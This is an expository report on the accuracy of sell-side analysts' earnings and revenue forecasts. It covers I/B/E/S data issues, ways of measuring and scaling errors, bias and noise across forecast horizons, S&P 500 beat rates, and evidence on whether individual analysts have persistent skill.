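# Analysts' Earnings and Revenue Forecasts: Differences in Accuracy and Methods of Combining Them

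## Earnings and revenue forecasts, the consensus, and how errors are measured

Sell-side analysts work at brokerages and investment banks and publish research on listed companies for investors. They recommend whether to buy or sell a company's shares and forecast its results, most often its earnings per share (EPS), which is profit divided by the number of shares. Many also forecast revenue, the money a company earns from customers before subtracting costs. Data vendors average the analysts' current forecasts to get the consensus, and investors, journalists and the companies themselves judge each quarter's results against it. A company "beats" the consensus when it reports more and "misses" when it reports less.

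An equal-weighted average gives every forecast the same weight, regardless of its age or the analyst's record. If some analysts are more accurate than others, or consistently too optimistic, an average that accounted for this might come closer to the reported figure. Testing this requires a record of each analyst's forecasts and their dates, and reported figures defined the same way as the figures being forecast. It also requires a measure of error that adjusts for how hard each company is to forecast.

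### What analysts forecast, and how I/B/E/S records it

A small error in revenue can become a large one in EPS. Ignoring tax, a company with revenue of $1,000 million, costs of $950 million and 100 million shares earns $50 million, or $0.50 a share. If revenue is 2 percent higher and costs don't change, EPS rises to $0.70, a gain of 40 percent. Costs usually rise with sales, which reduces the effect, but an EPS forecast also depends on margins, interest, tax and the share count. An analyst who forecasts revenue correctly can therefore still get EPS wrong, and an accurate EPS forecast may be the result of two errors that cancelled out.

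Most research on these forecasts uses the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System (I/B/E/S), a database once run by Thomson Reuters and now owned by the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). LSEG's *Broker Estimates* reports that the database collects forecasts from more than 950 firms and 18,000 analysts on over 22,000 companies. The Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam library guide describes two of its files. The Summary History is a monthly snapshot of the consensus and starts in 1976 for US companies. The Detail History is a daily record of individual forecasts that starts in 1983, and it is the only one of the two that researchers can use to study individual analysts.

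According to a 1998 I/B/E/S user guide, each entry in that file has a brokerage code, an analyst code, the period, the forecast and two dates. The analyst's code stays the same when the analyst changes employers, so a track record can span several jobs. The estimate date is the day the forecast entered the database, and the review date is the last day someone confirmed it. If a forecast has not changed for 80 days, the analyst may have forgotten about it or reaffirmed it last week, and the estimate date alone does not show which.

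*The Roles of Data Providers and Analysts in the Production* (Bochkay, Markov and colleagues, 2022) notes that analysts typically publish a report right after a company announces results. The report gives the analyst's calculation of what the company just earned and often includes new forecasts for later periods. Between announcements, analysts do not always revise their forecasts when they learn something new. In work by Zachary Kaplan, Chad Ham and colleagues, described by Washington University in St. Louis, an analyst's later publications, such as a new price target or a forecast for another quarter, predicted the error in that analyst's current-quarter forecast. The pattern was much stronger for good news, which is consistent with analysts leaving the closely watched current-quarter forecast low so that managers can beat it.

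There may also be fewer reported results to score forecasts against. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has proposed letting companies report semiannually instead of quarterly, and a company that switched would report results half as often. *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) criticizes the proposal.

Gaps in the I/B/E/S database affect analysts' track records. I/B/E/S rebuilt the detail file for the years before June 1993 from monthly archives, so at most two changes per analyst per month survive, and an algorithm estimated the dates on which analysts withdrew forecasts. Law (2023), in *Good-Bye I/B/E/S (or Not?)*, found that I/B/E/S began making some analysts anonymous in January 2017, and that by August 2021 this affected 21 percent of annual EPS forecasts for non-US companies, compared with about 1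 percent for US companies. Long records of individual analysts are therefore safer to use for US companies.

### Accounting earnings and street earnings

US companies must report earnings under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). GAAP earnings include one-off items such as a lawsuit settlement or a write-down of a failed acquisition. Analysts mostly forecast earnings without these items, and the adjusted figure that data vendors distribute is called "street earnings". *GAAP versus The Street* (Bradshaw and Sloan, 2002) documented a sharp increase over the previous 20 years in how often the two figures differ and by how much. Companies now routinely publish their own adjusted figures. *Do we really know what we think we know about investors' reliance* (Christensen, Lewis-Western and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 94 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one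 in 2020. The SEC requires companies to publish a reconciliation to GAAP alongside these figures.

Comparing a forecast with the wrong earnings figure can exaggerate its error. For the third quarter of 2016, analysts' consensus for Fifth Third Bank was $0.40 a share. The bank reported GAAP earnings of $0.65, which included $0.22 of gains that analysts had not expected. Without those gains, it earned $0.43, the street figure. The consensus was 3 cents below the street figure but 25 cents below the GAAP figure.

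Bochkay and colleagues use this example to explain a change in how I/B/E/S records results. Until September 2009, when a press release contained unexpected items, Thomson Reuters waited to see how most analysts treated them before recording the reported figure, then followed the majority. Most brokers adopted $0.65 for Fifth Third, so the old procedure would have produced a 25-cent beat. Since the change, staff have calculated the figure immediately, on the same basis analysts used in their forecasts before the release, which produced a 3-cent beat. Studies with data from before and after the change therefore mix the two procedures.

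The change also affected forecasts for the following quarter. Bochkay and colleagues compared announcements with and without likely unexpected items between 2005 and 2019. After the change, these forecasts became 9.45 percent more accurate and 5.94 percent less dispersed in the group with such items, relative to the group without them. The researchers suggest that analysts adopted the vendor's uniform definition, or spent less time measuring the past quarter and more on forecasting the next. If the first explanation is right, some of the apparent forecast error came from analysts disagreeing about which items to count.

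Some of that disagreement remains. LSEG's *IBES Actuals* says that the current rule aligns reported results with the basis most contributing analysts use. *Filling in the GAAPs in Individual Analysts' Street Earnings Forecasts* (the Management Science article) reports that analysts of the same company sometimes forecast different earnings metrics, which is an important source of the spread between their forecasts. An analyst who uses a minority basis can therefore look inaccurate even when the forecast is accurate on that basis.

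Researchers have calculated GAAP forecast errors by subtracting street forecasts from GAAP results, which mixes two definitions of earnings. In *Analysts' GAAP earnings forecasts and their implications for accounting research*, Bradshaw, Christensen and colleagues (2018) checked this practice after GAAP forecasts became available separately, and found that errors calculated this way contained 37 percent measurement error. The remedy is to compare forecasts with results that use the same definition of earnings. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) do this by scoring forecasts of GAAP earnings against reported GAAP earnings from the same database.

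### Measuring and scaling an error

If F is a forecast and A is the reported figure on the same basis, the forecast error is F − A, which is positive when the forecast was too high. The absolute error is the error without its sign. The squared error is the error multiplied by itself, so one 10-cent error counts as much as four 5-cent errors. Bias is the average of the signed errors over many forecasts. An analyst who is 5 cents too high half the time and 5 cents too low the other half has no bias but an average absolute error of 5 cents.

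The surprise is the reported figure minus the consensus. *When Everyone Misses on the Same Side* (Chiang, Dai and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the historical standard definition in research on market reactions to earnings. The surprise equals the consensus forecast error with the sign reversed. Some papers call the surprise the "forecast error", so a positive average forecast error can mean optimism in one paper and pessimism in another.

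Dispersion is the standard deviation of the analysts' latest forecasts before the announcement. In *Analyst Information Precision and Small Earnings Surprises*, Bissessur and Veenman use it to measure uncertainty. Low dispersion does not guarantee accuracy, since analysts can agree closely and all be wrong. The horizon is the time from the forecast to the announcement. Comparisons need to hold it fixed because next week's announcement is generally easier to forecast than next year's.

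Errors in cents per share are hard to compare across companies because they depend partly on how many shares each company has. A two-for-one share split halves earnings per share (EPS), so a 10-cent error becomes a 5-cent error even though the forecast is no more accurate. Dividing the error by the share price solves this, because the split halves the price too. Dividing by reported EPS also solves it and gives a percentage error.

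Percentage errors can be misleading when earnings are near zero. A forecast of 3 cents against reported earnings of 1 cent is 200 percent too high, while a forecast of $2.02 against $2.00 is 1 percent too high, though both are off by 2 cents. A few companies near break-even can therefore dominate an average over thousands. If earnings are exactly zero, the percentage error is undefined. If the company reports a loss, the percentage error has the wrong sign. For example, a forecast of +2 cents against a loss of 4 cents is 6 cents too high, but 6 divided by −4 gives −150 percent. Dividing by the absolute value of earnings corrects the sign, but the percentage can still be very large when earnings are near zero. This is less of a problem for revenue forecasts, since an established company seldom has revenue close to zero.

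Researchers often divide EPS forecast errors by share price because it is always positive, but this distorts comparisons in another way. Cheong and Thomas (2011), in *Why Do EPS Forecast Error and Dispersion Not Vary with Scale?*, found that the size of EPS errors hardly varies with the scale of the shares, whereas the size of errors in sales forecasts does. Their *Management of actual and forecast EPS* (2014) confirmed the EPS pattern in 184,227 company-quarters from 1993 to 2011. In that sample, the median share price was about $5 in the lowest tenth of companies and about $65 in the highest. A 3-cent error is 0.6 percent of the lower price and 0.05 percent of the higher one, so dividing by price makes analysts of the expensive shares appear about 13 times as accurate even when their errors in cents are the same.

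Cheong and Thomas attribute the pattern to managers of high-priced companies, who they say smooth earnings more heavily with accruals (accounting entries that move income and costs between periods) and guide analysts closer to the number they expect to report. Investors seem to know this, since each extra cent of surprise went with a price change of as much as 90 cents in the highest-priced group, ten times the response in the lowest-priced group. Errors in cents are therefore not directly comparable across companies either, and a claim that one set of companies is more predictable than another should hold under more than one method of scaling.

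### Relative accuracy: five analysts and one quarter

Comparing analysts only within the same company and period avoids most of these difficulties. Relative accuracy expresses an analyst's absolute error as a deviation from the average for everyone forecasting that figure:

relative accuracy = (analyst's absolute error − average absolute error) ÷ average absolute error

Zero means an average error, −50 percent means half the average error, and lower is better. Dividing by the average error removes differences in how hard companies are to forecast. Suppose an analyst's typical error is the product of the company's difficulty and the analyst's imprecision. A chipmaker in a slump might be four times as hard to forecast as a water utility, but that factor of four multiplies both the analyst's error and the average error, so it cancels. The effects of share splits, share prices and currencies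 cancel in the same way.

Suppose five analysts forecast one company's quarterly EPS, all on the same basis, and the company reports $1.04.

| Analyst | Forecast | Days since last revision | Error | Absolute error | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.99 | 12 | −5¢ | 5¢ | 0% |
| B | $1.01 | 20 | −3¢ | 3¢ | −40% |
| C | $1.02 | 9 | −2¢ | 2¢ | −60% |
| D | $1.05 | 25 | +1¢ | 1¢ | −80% |
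| E | $1.18 | 130 | +14¢ | 14¢ | +180% |

The forecasts add up to $5.25, so the consensus is $1.05 and the surprise is −1 cent, a narrow miss. The forecasts differ from the consensus by −6, −4, −3, 0 and +13 cents. The squares of these differences add up to 230. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of analysts, and taking the square root gives a dispersion of about 7.6 cents. The average absolute error is 5 cents, but the consensus is off by only 1 cent because E's high forecast offset three low ones. E accounts for 56 percent of the total absolute error and 83 percent of the squared error.

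The median, or middle value, of the same forecasts is $1.02, so the same earnings beat it by 2 cents. Vendors differ in which measure they use. LSEG measures beats and misses against the mean, while Infront Analytics' *Number of Estimates* describes FactSet's consensus as usually the median of estimates from the last 100 days.

E last revised 130 days ago, before the previous quarter's results came out. Without E, the mean falls to $1.0175, the miss becomes a beat of 2.25 cents, and dispersion drops to 2.5 cents, so this one old forecast accounted for two-thirds of the apparent disagreement. The median barely moves, from $1.02 to $1.015, because a single stale forecast affects it much less than it affects the mean. But if three of the five forecasts were stale and all lay above the fresh ones, the median would be a stale forecast.

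Dropping E also made the average less accurate in this quarter, because E's error happened to offset the others'. We would need data from many quarters to tell whether discarding or down-weighting old forecasts improves accuracy.

Relative accuracy depends on which other analysts are in the comparison. If E is removed, the average absolute error falls to 2.75 cents, and A goes from exactly average to 82 percent worse than average with the same forecast. A large unforeseen shock also distorts the scores. If a plant stoppage had cut earnings to $0.74, the five absolute errors would have been 25, 27, 28, 31 and 44 cents. A would then rank first, at −19 percent, because its forecast was the lowest, and D would fall from first place to exactly average. Relative accuracy in a single quarter is therefore weak evidence of skill, even though the measure largely removes differences in how hard companies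 are to forecast.

Stale forecasts also complicate the published consensus. Stockopedia's *About our estimates data* says the policy of Refinitiv, a former owner of I/B/E/S, is to keep no stale estimates and to review all those older than 100 days. *Truncating Optimism* (Kaplan, Martin and Xie, 2021) found that I/B/E/S removed 6 percent of one-quarter-ahead forecasts before computing the consensus, but did not follow the stated rule in choosing them. *How Optimistic Earnings Forecasts Are Kept in Check*, a post by the same researchers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that about half of stale estimates stayed in, and that an optimistic estimate was about ten times as likely to be removed when its removal would let the company meet or beat the consensus.

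The removals still made the consensus more accurate, which Kaplan and his coauthors attribute to companies pointing out optimistic forecasts that really were poor. Because the vendor has already filtered the published consensus, tests of a new weighting have to compare it with the equal-weighted average of the same forecasts to isolate the gain from the weights.

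## How accurate the average forecast is, by horizon and over time

The consensus forecast of a company's annual earnings is on average too high a year before the announcement. It becomes more accurate as the announcement approaches, and most large US companies report more than the final consensus. Whether analysts beat a simple rule, such as assuming earnings will match last year's, depends heavily on how far ahead they are forecasting.

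### Bias, noise and missing information

The consensus can be wrong because analysts misread the information they have, because their forecasts vary for no good reason, or because the result depended on something nobody knew. De Silva and Thesmar (2024), in *Noise in Expectations*, measured these sources of error by comparing analysts with statistical models. In the working-paper version, which has the same title, de Silva and Thesmar (2021) write a company's reported earnings, A, as the sum of three parts:

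A = x + z + u

Here x is the best forecast anyone could make from the company's published accounts and share price. The second part, z, is what the analysts' additional information contributes, and u is what nobody could foresee. The consensus, F, also has three parts:

F = g + z + n

In this equation g is the analysts' own reading of the published data, and n is noise, which is unrelated to any information about the company. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the forecast error:

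F − A = (g − x) + n − u

The three terms on the right are uncorrelated, so their cross-products average out when we square the error and take the mean over many forecasts:

analysts' mean squared error = average of (g − x)² + variance of n + variance of u

A statistical model that forecasts x misses both z and u, so its mean squared error is the variance of z plus the variance of u. The unforeseeable part is the same for both and cancels in the difference:

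analysts' error − model's error = predictable error + noise − information advantage

The predictable error is the average of (g − x)², and the information advantage is the variance of z. De Silva and Thesmar call the predictable error "bias", but it includes errors that cancel out in a signed average. Suppose analysts' forecasts are 5 cents too high for every shrinking company and 5 cents too low for every growing one, and the two groups are equally large. The signed errors average zero, but the predictable error is 25 squared cents, because anyone who knew which companies were growing could correct every forecast.

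The split assumes that analysts give their additional information the right weight and that the model extracts everything useful from the public record. If a jump in the oil price is public knowledge but missing from the model's data, the calculation counts the analysts' knowledge of it as an information advantage.

### Analysts against simple rules, one to three years ahead

De Silva and Thesmar tested this on non-financial US companies that announced results between 1990 and 2020. To exclude stale forecasts, they defined the consensus as the median of the forecasts analysts issued within 45 days of the previous annual announcement. They compared it with a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest annual EPS, and with seven machine-learning models, each trained on the preceding five years of accounting and share-price data. The table shows each method's mean squared error as a percentage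 of the average squared EPS.

| Horizon | Company-years | Analysts | No-change forecast | Best of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47,542 | 11.0% | 20.1% | 15.6% |
| 2 years | 39,973 | 36.7% | 34.9% | 26.2% |
| 3 years | 10,831 | 42.4% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

Taking square roots of these figures puts the analysts' typical error at about 33 percent of typical EPS one year ahead and about 65 percent three years ahead. At one year, analysts had roughly half the squared error of the no-change forecast and were more accurate than all seven models. At two and three years, they were less accurate than all seven models and even the simple no-change forecast.

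Forecasts were less accurate at longer horizons because both predictable error and noise increased. On average across the seven models, predictable error rose from 2.4 percent of squared EPS at one year to 11.4 percent at two and 12.6 percent at three. Noise rose from 1.6 to 5.2 to 8.7 percent. Fewer companies have three-year forecasts, and those that do are mostly larger, older and more profitable. But when de Silva and Thesmar kept only companies with forecasts at all three horizons, both components still rose steadily.

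At a one-year horizon, analysts' information advantage was 5.7 percent, larger than their predictable error and noise combined, which is why their forecasts were the more accurate ones. In the 2021 version of their study, de Silva and Thesmar found that this advantage was roughly constant across horizons, but in the published version they conclude that it "decays rapidly". The earlier result was sensitive to the assumption about how analysts use their additional information. When the model allowed them to overweight it, they did so at long horizons, and the information advantage declined slightly. The published conclusion is also more plausible, since a conversation with management about current orders should reveal more about this year's profit than about profit three years from now. In both versions, predictable error and noise increase with the horizon.

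The consensus forecasts still contained noise. De Silva and Thesmar estimated in 2021 that averaging the forecasts of an unlimited number of analysts, instead of using one analyst's forecast, would cut noise from 1.8 to 0.4 percent of squared EPS at one year, but only from 6.5 to 3.2 percent at three years. The remaining noise is common to the analysts, so averaging cannot remove it.

Noise and predictable error in analysts' forecasts rise with the horizon, whereas standard theories of forecasting predict that both should shrink. In those theories, a forecaster who knows that earnings tend to return to a long-run average should rely more on that average and less on the latest noisy news at long horizons. De Silva and Thesmar propose that analysts mix a rational forecast with a rough default that starts from current earnings and varies randomly. The default gets more weight as the rational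 forecast becomes harder to make. They fitted this model to the rise in noise and predictable error, so reproducing that rise is weak evidence for the model. The model also correctly predicted two patterns they had not fitted it to. Analysts disagree more at longer horizons, and forecasts are noisier for companies with volatile earnings.

Noise can also be mistaken for a psychological bias. Researchers often test for overreaction by checking whether an upward revision tends to be followed by a result below the new forecast. But a random upward error in a forecast makes the revision larger and also leaves the forecast too high, so the two are linked even if the analyst responds to news correctly on average. The published version shows that noise growing with the horizon can by itself switch a test's result from underreaction to overreaction.

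Analysts do less well at one year in an older study, *Experts' earning forecasts* (Guedj and Bouchaud, 2018), which examined annual EPS from 1987 to 2004 for 1,663 companies in the United States, 445 in the European Union, 402 in Japan and 302 in the United Kingdom. Eleven months before the announcement, the no-change forecast had about the same error as the consensus and was markedly less biased. The two studies use similar horizons, so the difference probably lies in how they treated extreme cases. Guedj and Bouchaud divided earnings by share price, so companies with very low share prices have a large influence on the average squared error. De Silva and Thesmar measured EPS in dollars for this comparison, capped extreme values of current EPS and used only fresh forecasts. For a typical US company, analysts' one-year forecasts do improve somewhat on last year's figure, but their advantage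 is less certain when a few extreme results dominate the average.

Guedj and Bouchaud also found that the consensus error was 3 to 10 times as large as the dispersion of the analysts' forecasts. Elsewhere their paper gives ratios of about 20 for Japan and the United Kingdom and about 40 for all US companies. They took this as strong evidence of herding, reasoning that independent and rational analysts should disagree by about as much as they err. That argument fails when analysts share the same information, because an event nobody foresaw shifts all their errors together. In the earlier example of five analysts, a plant stoppage that cut EPS to $0.74 would have left the consensus 31 cents too high and the dispersion unchanged at 7.6 cents, a ratio of about 4 even though no analyst copied another.

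The dispersion of analysts' forecasts gives some indication of how reliable their consensus is. Across S&P companies, dispersion had a correlation of 0.46 with the size of the consensus error. But the fitted line had a positive intercept, so the expected error was above zero even when analysts agreed perfectly.

### Why forecasts are too high on average, yet most companies beat them

Guedj and Bouchaud found that the consensus was too high by about 60 percent of EPS a year before the announcement and about 10 percent a month before. Yet in many of the same years, most companies met or beat their forecasts. In *Trends in analyst earnings forecast properties*, Ciccone (2005) found that the last average forecast before the quarter ended was above the reported figure in only 40 percent of 120,022 company-quarters from 1990 to 2001. Annual forecasts gave similar results.

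The forecast horizon explains part of this. Analysts start high and cut their forecasts as information arrives, so the final forecast that a company has to beat is lower than the one investors saw a year earlier. But Guedj and Bouchaud still found a 10 percent upward bias with one month to go, so the horizon doesn't explain all of it.

Most of the remaining disagreement about whether forecasts are optimistic or pessimistic comes from the difference between an average error and a typical one. Suppose eight of ten companies beat the consensus by 2 cents, one matches it, and one misses by 40 cents. The errors, measured as forecast minus actual earnings, add up to +24 cents, so the forecasts were too high by an average of 2.4 cents. The median error is −2 cents because 80 percent of the companies beat the consensus. The forecasts were therefore optimistic on average, even though most of them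 were too low.

Earnings surprises do have this lopsided shape. In Ciccone's sample, forecasts were too high for 34 percent of the company-quarters that ended in a profit and 64 percent of those that ended in a loss. The average absolute error was 6 cents for profits and 23 cents for losses, and losses made up 21.5 percent of the sample. By a rough calculation, if overestimates and underestimates were equally large within each group, profitable quarters would lower the average error (forecast minus actual) by about 1.5 cents and loss-making quarters would raise it by about 1.4 cents. The average would then be close to zero, even though companies met or beat the forecast 60 percent of the time. If misses were somewhat larger than beats within each group, the average forecast would be too optimistic.

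Sorting companies by their reported earnings exaggerates the contrast between profitable and loss-making companies, because an unexpected collapse in earnings moves a company into the loss group. Ciccone therefore repeated the comparison with companies sorted by the earnings analysts had expected. The general pattern held, but forecasts for the loss group were less optimistic than in the first comparison, and from 1999 to 2001 fewer than half of those forecasts were too high.

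Companies can also lower the forecast they have to beat by issuing guidance, their own public forecast of their results. If the consensus is $1.05 and a company expects to earn $1.02, it can announce a range of $0.98 to $1.00. Analysts cut their forecasts to about $0.99, and the company then beats the consensus by 3 cents instead of missing it by 3 cents. Companies have a strong incentive to do this because share prices fall more after a miss than they rise after a beat, according to evidence cited by Ciccone. By January 1997, Microsoft had met or beaten the consensus in 41 of 42 consecutive quarters, which would have been extraordinarily unlikely if its results had been about equally likely to fall on either side of the forecast.

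Public guidance usually lowers expectations. Butters (2026), in FactSet's *Earnings Insight*, classifies guidance as negative when it is below the previous day's average EPS forecast. Over the past ten years, an average of 58 percent of quarterly guidance from S&P 500 companies was negative. Over the same period, analysts reduced their combined EPS forecast for the index by an average of 2.5 percent during each quarter.

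For these large companies, though, forecast cuts cannot explain all the beats. The January issue of FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) reports that over ten years, 76 percent of S&P 500 companies beat the average EPS forecast, and combined earnings were 7.0 percent above forecast. If the forecast is 100 at the start of a quarter, a typical cut lowers it to 97.5, and earnings 7 percent above that are about 104. The starting forecast was therefore also too low, and the cut widened the beat. This calculation is approximate because the average cut and the average surprise combine companies in slightly different ways.

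The second quarter of 2026 supports the same conclusion. According to Butters, analysts raised their combined forecast during the first two months of that quarter, and 87 percent of companies still beat the consensus. Something other than downward revisions must have kept those forecasts low. Evidence that analysts withhold good news from their current-quarter forecasts suggests they may have been cautious from the start, but the economy may instead have done better than expected.

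The 7 percent figure is based on a combined total, which gives the most weight to companies with large profits. By that measure, the final consensus for large US companies has been too low even on average, so the old finding of optimism does not apply to it. Guedj and Bouchaud found the smallest upward bias in S&P companies and a larger one among smaller companies. Subtracting a standard "optimism correction" from every forecast would therefore make the final forecasts for large companies worse.

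### From the late 1980s to the 2020s

Short-horizon forecasts became more accurate and less optimistic during the 1990s. In Ciccone's data, the average absolute error fell from 15 cents a share in 1991 to 9 cents in 2001, and from 59 to 42 percent of reported EPS. The share of forecasts that were too high fell from 54 to 37 percent. Most of the gain in accuracy came from companies reporting losses, where the average error dropped from 48 to 16 cents, compared with a drop from 8 to 5 cents for profitable companies. The sample tripled over the decade, so some of the change may come from changes in which companies the database covered.

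Guedj and Bouchaud found a much larger improvement. By the end of their sample, the error for S&P companies was about one-fifth of what it had been in the late 1980s. But they measured errors relative to share prices, which rose strongly over that period, and that alone would have made forecasts look better. Ciccone's errors in cents do not have this problem, and they indicate a smaller but still substantial improvement.

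Ciccone considered whether companies had produced the trend by managing their earnings toward the forecast or guiding analysts to a number they could beat. He looked at companies that seemed unlikely to do either, such as those that missed the consensus, reported losses or had widely dispersed forecasts. Errors and dispersion fell by similar amounts in these groups, and he concluded that fear of lawsuits explained the trends better. Warning investors early about a loss makes a company less exposed to a suit when the share price falls, and also makes analysts' forecasts more accurate.

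A company that missed the consensus may still have guided analysts down beforehand, which weakens the test. Warnings meant to protect against lawsuits are also hard to distinguish from those meant to make the consensus easier to beat, since both lower it before the announcement. Better information may also have contributed, but Ciccone did not test that explanation.

The improvement was uneven. Guedj and Bouchaud found that forecasts were strongly optimistic in the early 1990s, had almost no optimistic bias from 1993 to 1995, and became more optimistic again during the internet bubble. By 2003 the bias was small again three months before the announcement, but still noticeable at six months. A constant bias correction estimated in one of these periods would have been wrong in the next.

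Butters's FactSet figures continue the history for large companies. Analysts cut the combined EPS forecast during a quarter by an average of 2.2 percent over the past five years, 2.5 percent over ten, 3.2 percent over fifteen and 4.2 percent over twenty. Separating these overlapping periods gives an average cut of about 7 percent from mid-2006 to mid-2011, which includes the financial crisis, about 4.6 percent in the next five years and 2.8 percent in the five after that. Forecasts at the start of a quarter have needed progressively smaller cuts, but a period without a comparable banking crisis would produce smaller cuts even if analysts had learned nothing.

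Crises also interrupt the usual positive surprises. According to the January issue of FactSet's report, S&P 500 earnings growth exceeded what analysts expected when the quarter ended in 37 of 40 recent quarters. The exceptions were the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic began, and the last two quarters of 2022. A record based mostly on ordinary quarters therefore understates how wrong the consensus can be when one shock affects many companies at once.

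The share of companies that beat the forecast has probably risen less since 2000 than the difference between Ciccone's overall rate of 60 percent and FactSet's rate of about 76 percent implies. Ciccone's rate includes small and loss-making companies, whereas FactSet's covers large and mostly profitable ones. Among Ciccone's profitable companies, 73 percent already met or beat the forecast in 2000. That figure includes exact matches, which FactSet does not count as beats, so the share may still have risen somewhat.

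### Revenue against EPS, and the latest beat rates

Companies beat revenue forecasts less often than EPS forecasts. First Trust's *Factoid* (2025), which uses FactSet data, puts the five-year average beat rate for S&P 500 companies at 78 percent for EPS and 70 percent for revenue. The ten-year averages are 75 and 66 percent.

The table adds recent quarters. The 2025 figures come from the December 2025 and February 2026 issues of FactSet's *Earnings Insight*. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Butters, and the EPS figure for the third quarter comes from MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026).

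| Quarter | Companies that had reported | Beat EPS consensus | Beat revenue consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 99% | 83% | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | 96% | 73% | 73% |
| Q2 2026 | 99% | 87% | 77% |
| Q3 2026 | over 88% | 84% | – |

The gap was wider in an early count for the third quarter of 2026, when about 24 percent of companies had reported. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026) gives beat rates of 83 percent for EPS and 66 percent for revenue. Companies that report early are not a random sample, so the final revenue figure could differ considerably.

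If forecasts were unbiased and their errors symmetrical, about half of companies would beat them. The 70 percent beat rate for revenue is closer to half than the 78 percent rate for earnings, so revenue forecasts are less one-sided. Beat rates measure the direction of errors, not their size, so the lower rate does not mean that revenue forecasts are less accurate.

EPS should usually be harder to forecast than revenue in percentage terms, because an error in revenue produces a larger percentage error in profit, even when costs adjust. For the company in the earlier example, which keeps 5 percent of its revenue as profit, a 1 percent revenue shortfall would still cut profit by 4.8 percent if costs fell by 0.8 percent.

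Managers also have more ways to reach an EPS target than a revenue target. They can delay spending, buy back shares or exclude a cost from adjusted earnings, none of which changes revenue. This may partly explain the gap between EPS and revenue beat rates. If managers steer EPS to just above the consensus, the final EPS forecast could also be more accurate in cents.

The share of companies that beat the consensus EPS forecast is a poor guide to forecast accuracy. In the third quarter of 2026, that share was above its five-year average, yet the consensus was closer than usual to actual earnings for the index as a whole. Combined earnings were only 2.7 percent above forecasts, compared with a five-year average of 7.5 percent, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). That was on course to be the narrowest margin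 in about four years.

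## Whether some analysts are persistently more accurate than others

An analyst has persistent skill if their relative accuracy in one period predicts their relative accuracy in the next. This is a stricter requirement than having a good record, because when thousands of people forecast the same companies, some will do well for years by luck.

Suppose 1,000 analysts are equally able, so each has an even chance of beating the median of their peers in any quarter. Over 12 quarters there are 4,096 equally likely sequences of wins and losses, and 79 of them, or 1.9 percent, contain at least ten wins. About 19 of the 1,000 analysts will therefore have such a record by chance, and in later quarters they will beat the median half the time on average.

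Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 analysts are skilled and beat the median 65 percent of the time, while the other 900 beat it 48.3 percent of the time. About 28 analysts will then beat the median in ten or more quarters, 15 from the skilled group and 13 from the rest. These 28 will have beaten the median in at least 83 percent of the earlier quarters, but they will beat it in only about 57 percent of later ones.

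One way to look for skill is to check whether analysts with good records go on to do well, which tests persistence directly. The other is to check whether there are more good records than luck would produce, as here, where there were 28 instead of the 19 expected by chance. This method needs no follow-up period, but it can easily miss small differences in skill.

### How forecast age changed the answer

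O'Brien (1990), in *Forecast Accuracy of Individual Analysts in 9 Industries*, studied forecasts from 1975 to 1981 and found no systematic differences in accuracy between analysts. One test compared the analysts' average accuracy, and another compared the spread of their records with the spread expected if each year's relative performance were random.

Sinha, Brown and Das (1997), in *A Re-Examination of Financial Analysts' Differential Earnings Forecast Accuracy*, reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that O'Brien and the authors of five other studies had missed the differences because they made little or no allowance for the age of the forecasts. The size of an analyst's error can be thought of as a sum:

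size of error = difficulty of that company and year + effect of forecast age + analyst's skill + luck

Comparing analysts within the same company and year removes the first term but not the effect of a forecast's age. Suppose analyst A's errors are 1 cent smaller than analyst B's when both forecast on the same day, and errors grow by 1 cent for every ten days of age. If the ages of their forecasts vary at random between 0 and 100 days, the difference in age typically shifts the comparison by about 4 cents in either direction, which makes the 1-cent difference in skill hard to detect.

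Ignoring the age of forecasts can also create the appearance of skill. If A and B are equally able but A always revises ten days later, A will look 1 cent more accurate every year. An investor could get the same benefit by choosing the more recent forecast, without knowing either analyst's record.

Sinha and colleagues used a regression that allowed for the effect of a forecast's age on its error. They also compared each forecast with one by a randomly chosen analyst who had forecast the same company's earnings for the same year on or around the same date. Both methods showed differences in accuracy between analysts, and how often the analysts issued forecasts did not explain these differences.

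The researchers then tested whether the differences in accuracy lasted by classifying analysts on one to four years of forecasts and following them into later years. An analyst counted as superior on a company only after ranking as superior in every year of the classification period. Superior analysts generally stayed superior, but inferior ones did not stay inferior. Persistence was strongest when the classification used a single year.

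### How much of a lead survives into the next year

Sinha and colleagues established that the differences exist, but statistically significant differences can still be too small to matter. Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues (2004), in *Are all analysts equal?*, measured the size of the differences in cents. For US companies from 1984 to 2002, they took each analyst's latest forecast of annual EPS as of six months before the company's fiscal year-end and dropped forecasts more than 100 days old. The most accurate analyst on each company scored 1, the least accurate scored 0, and the others were spaced evenly in between. The sample averaged about 2,500 analysts and 3,600 companies a year.

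An analyst's score on a company in one year had a correlation of only 0.04 with their score on the same company the next year. For an analyst's average score across all the companies they covered, the correlation was 0.08. Averaging across companies removes some of the luck, so the higher figure is a better guide to general ability.

Chan and colleagues also divided analysts into quartiles by their scores over the previous three years, or fewer for analysts with shorter records, and compared the groups' errors in the following year. They did the same for brokerage firms. The table gives the median absolute error, in cents per share, for the best and worst quartiles.

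| Record used for the ranking | Past error: best quarter | Past error: worst quarter | Next year: best quarter | Next year: worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst on one company | 9.5¢ | 22.4¢ | 15.8¢ | 16.5¢ |
| Analyst on all companies | 12.7¢ | 20.1¢ | 14.5¢ | 14.9¢ |
| Brokerage firm | 14.2¢ | 20.2¢ | 15.8¢ | 16.4¢ |

On a single company, the best analysts' lead in accuracy over the worst shrank from 12.9 cents to 0.7 cents, about 4 percent of the error. Across all the companies an analyst covered, it shrank from 7.5 cents to about 0.4 cents. The second comparison is harder to interpret because the best and worst analysts may cover different companies, some harder to forecast than others.

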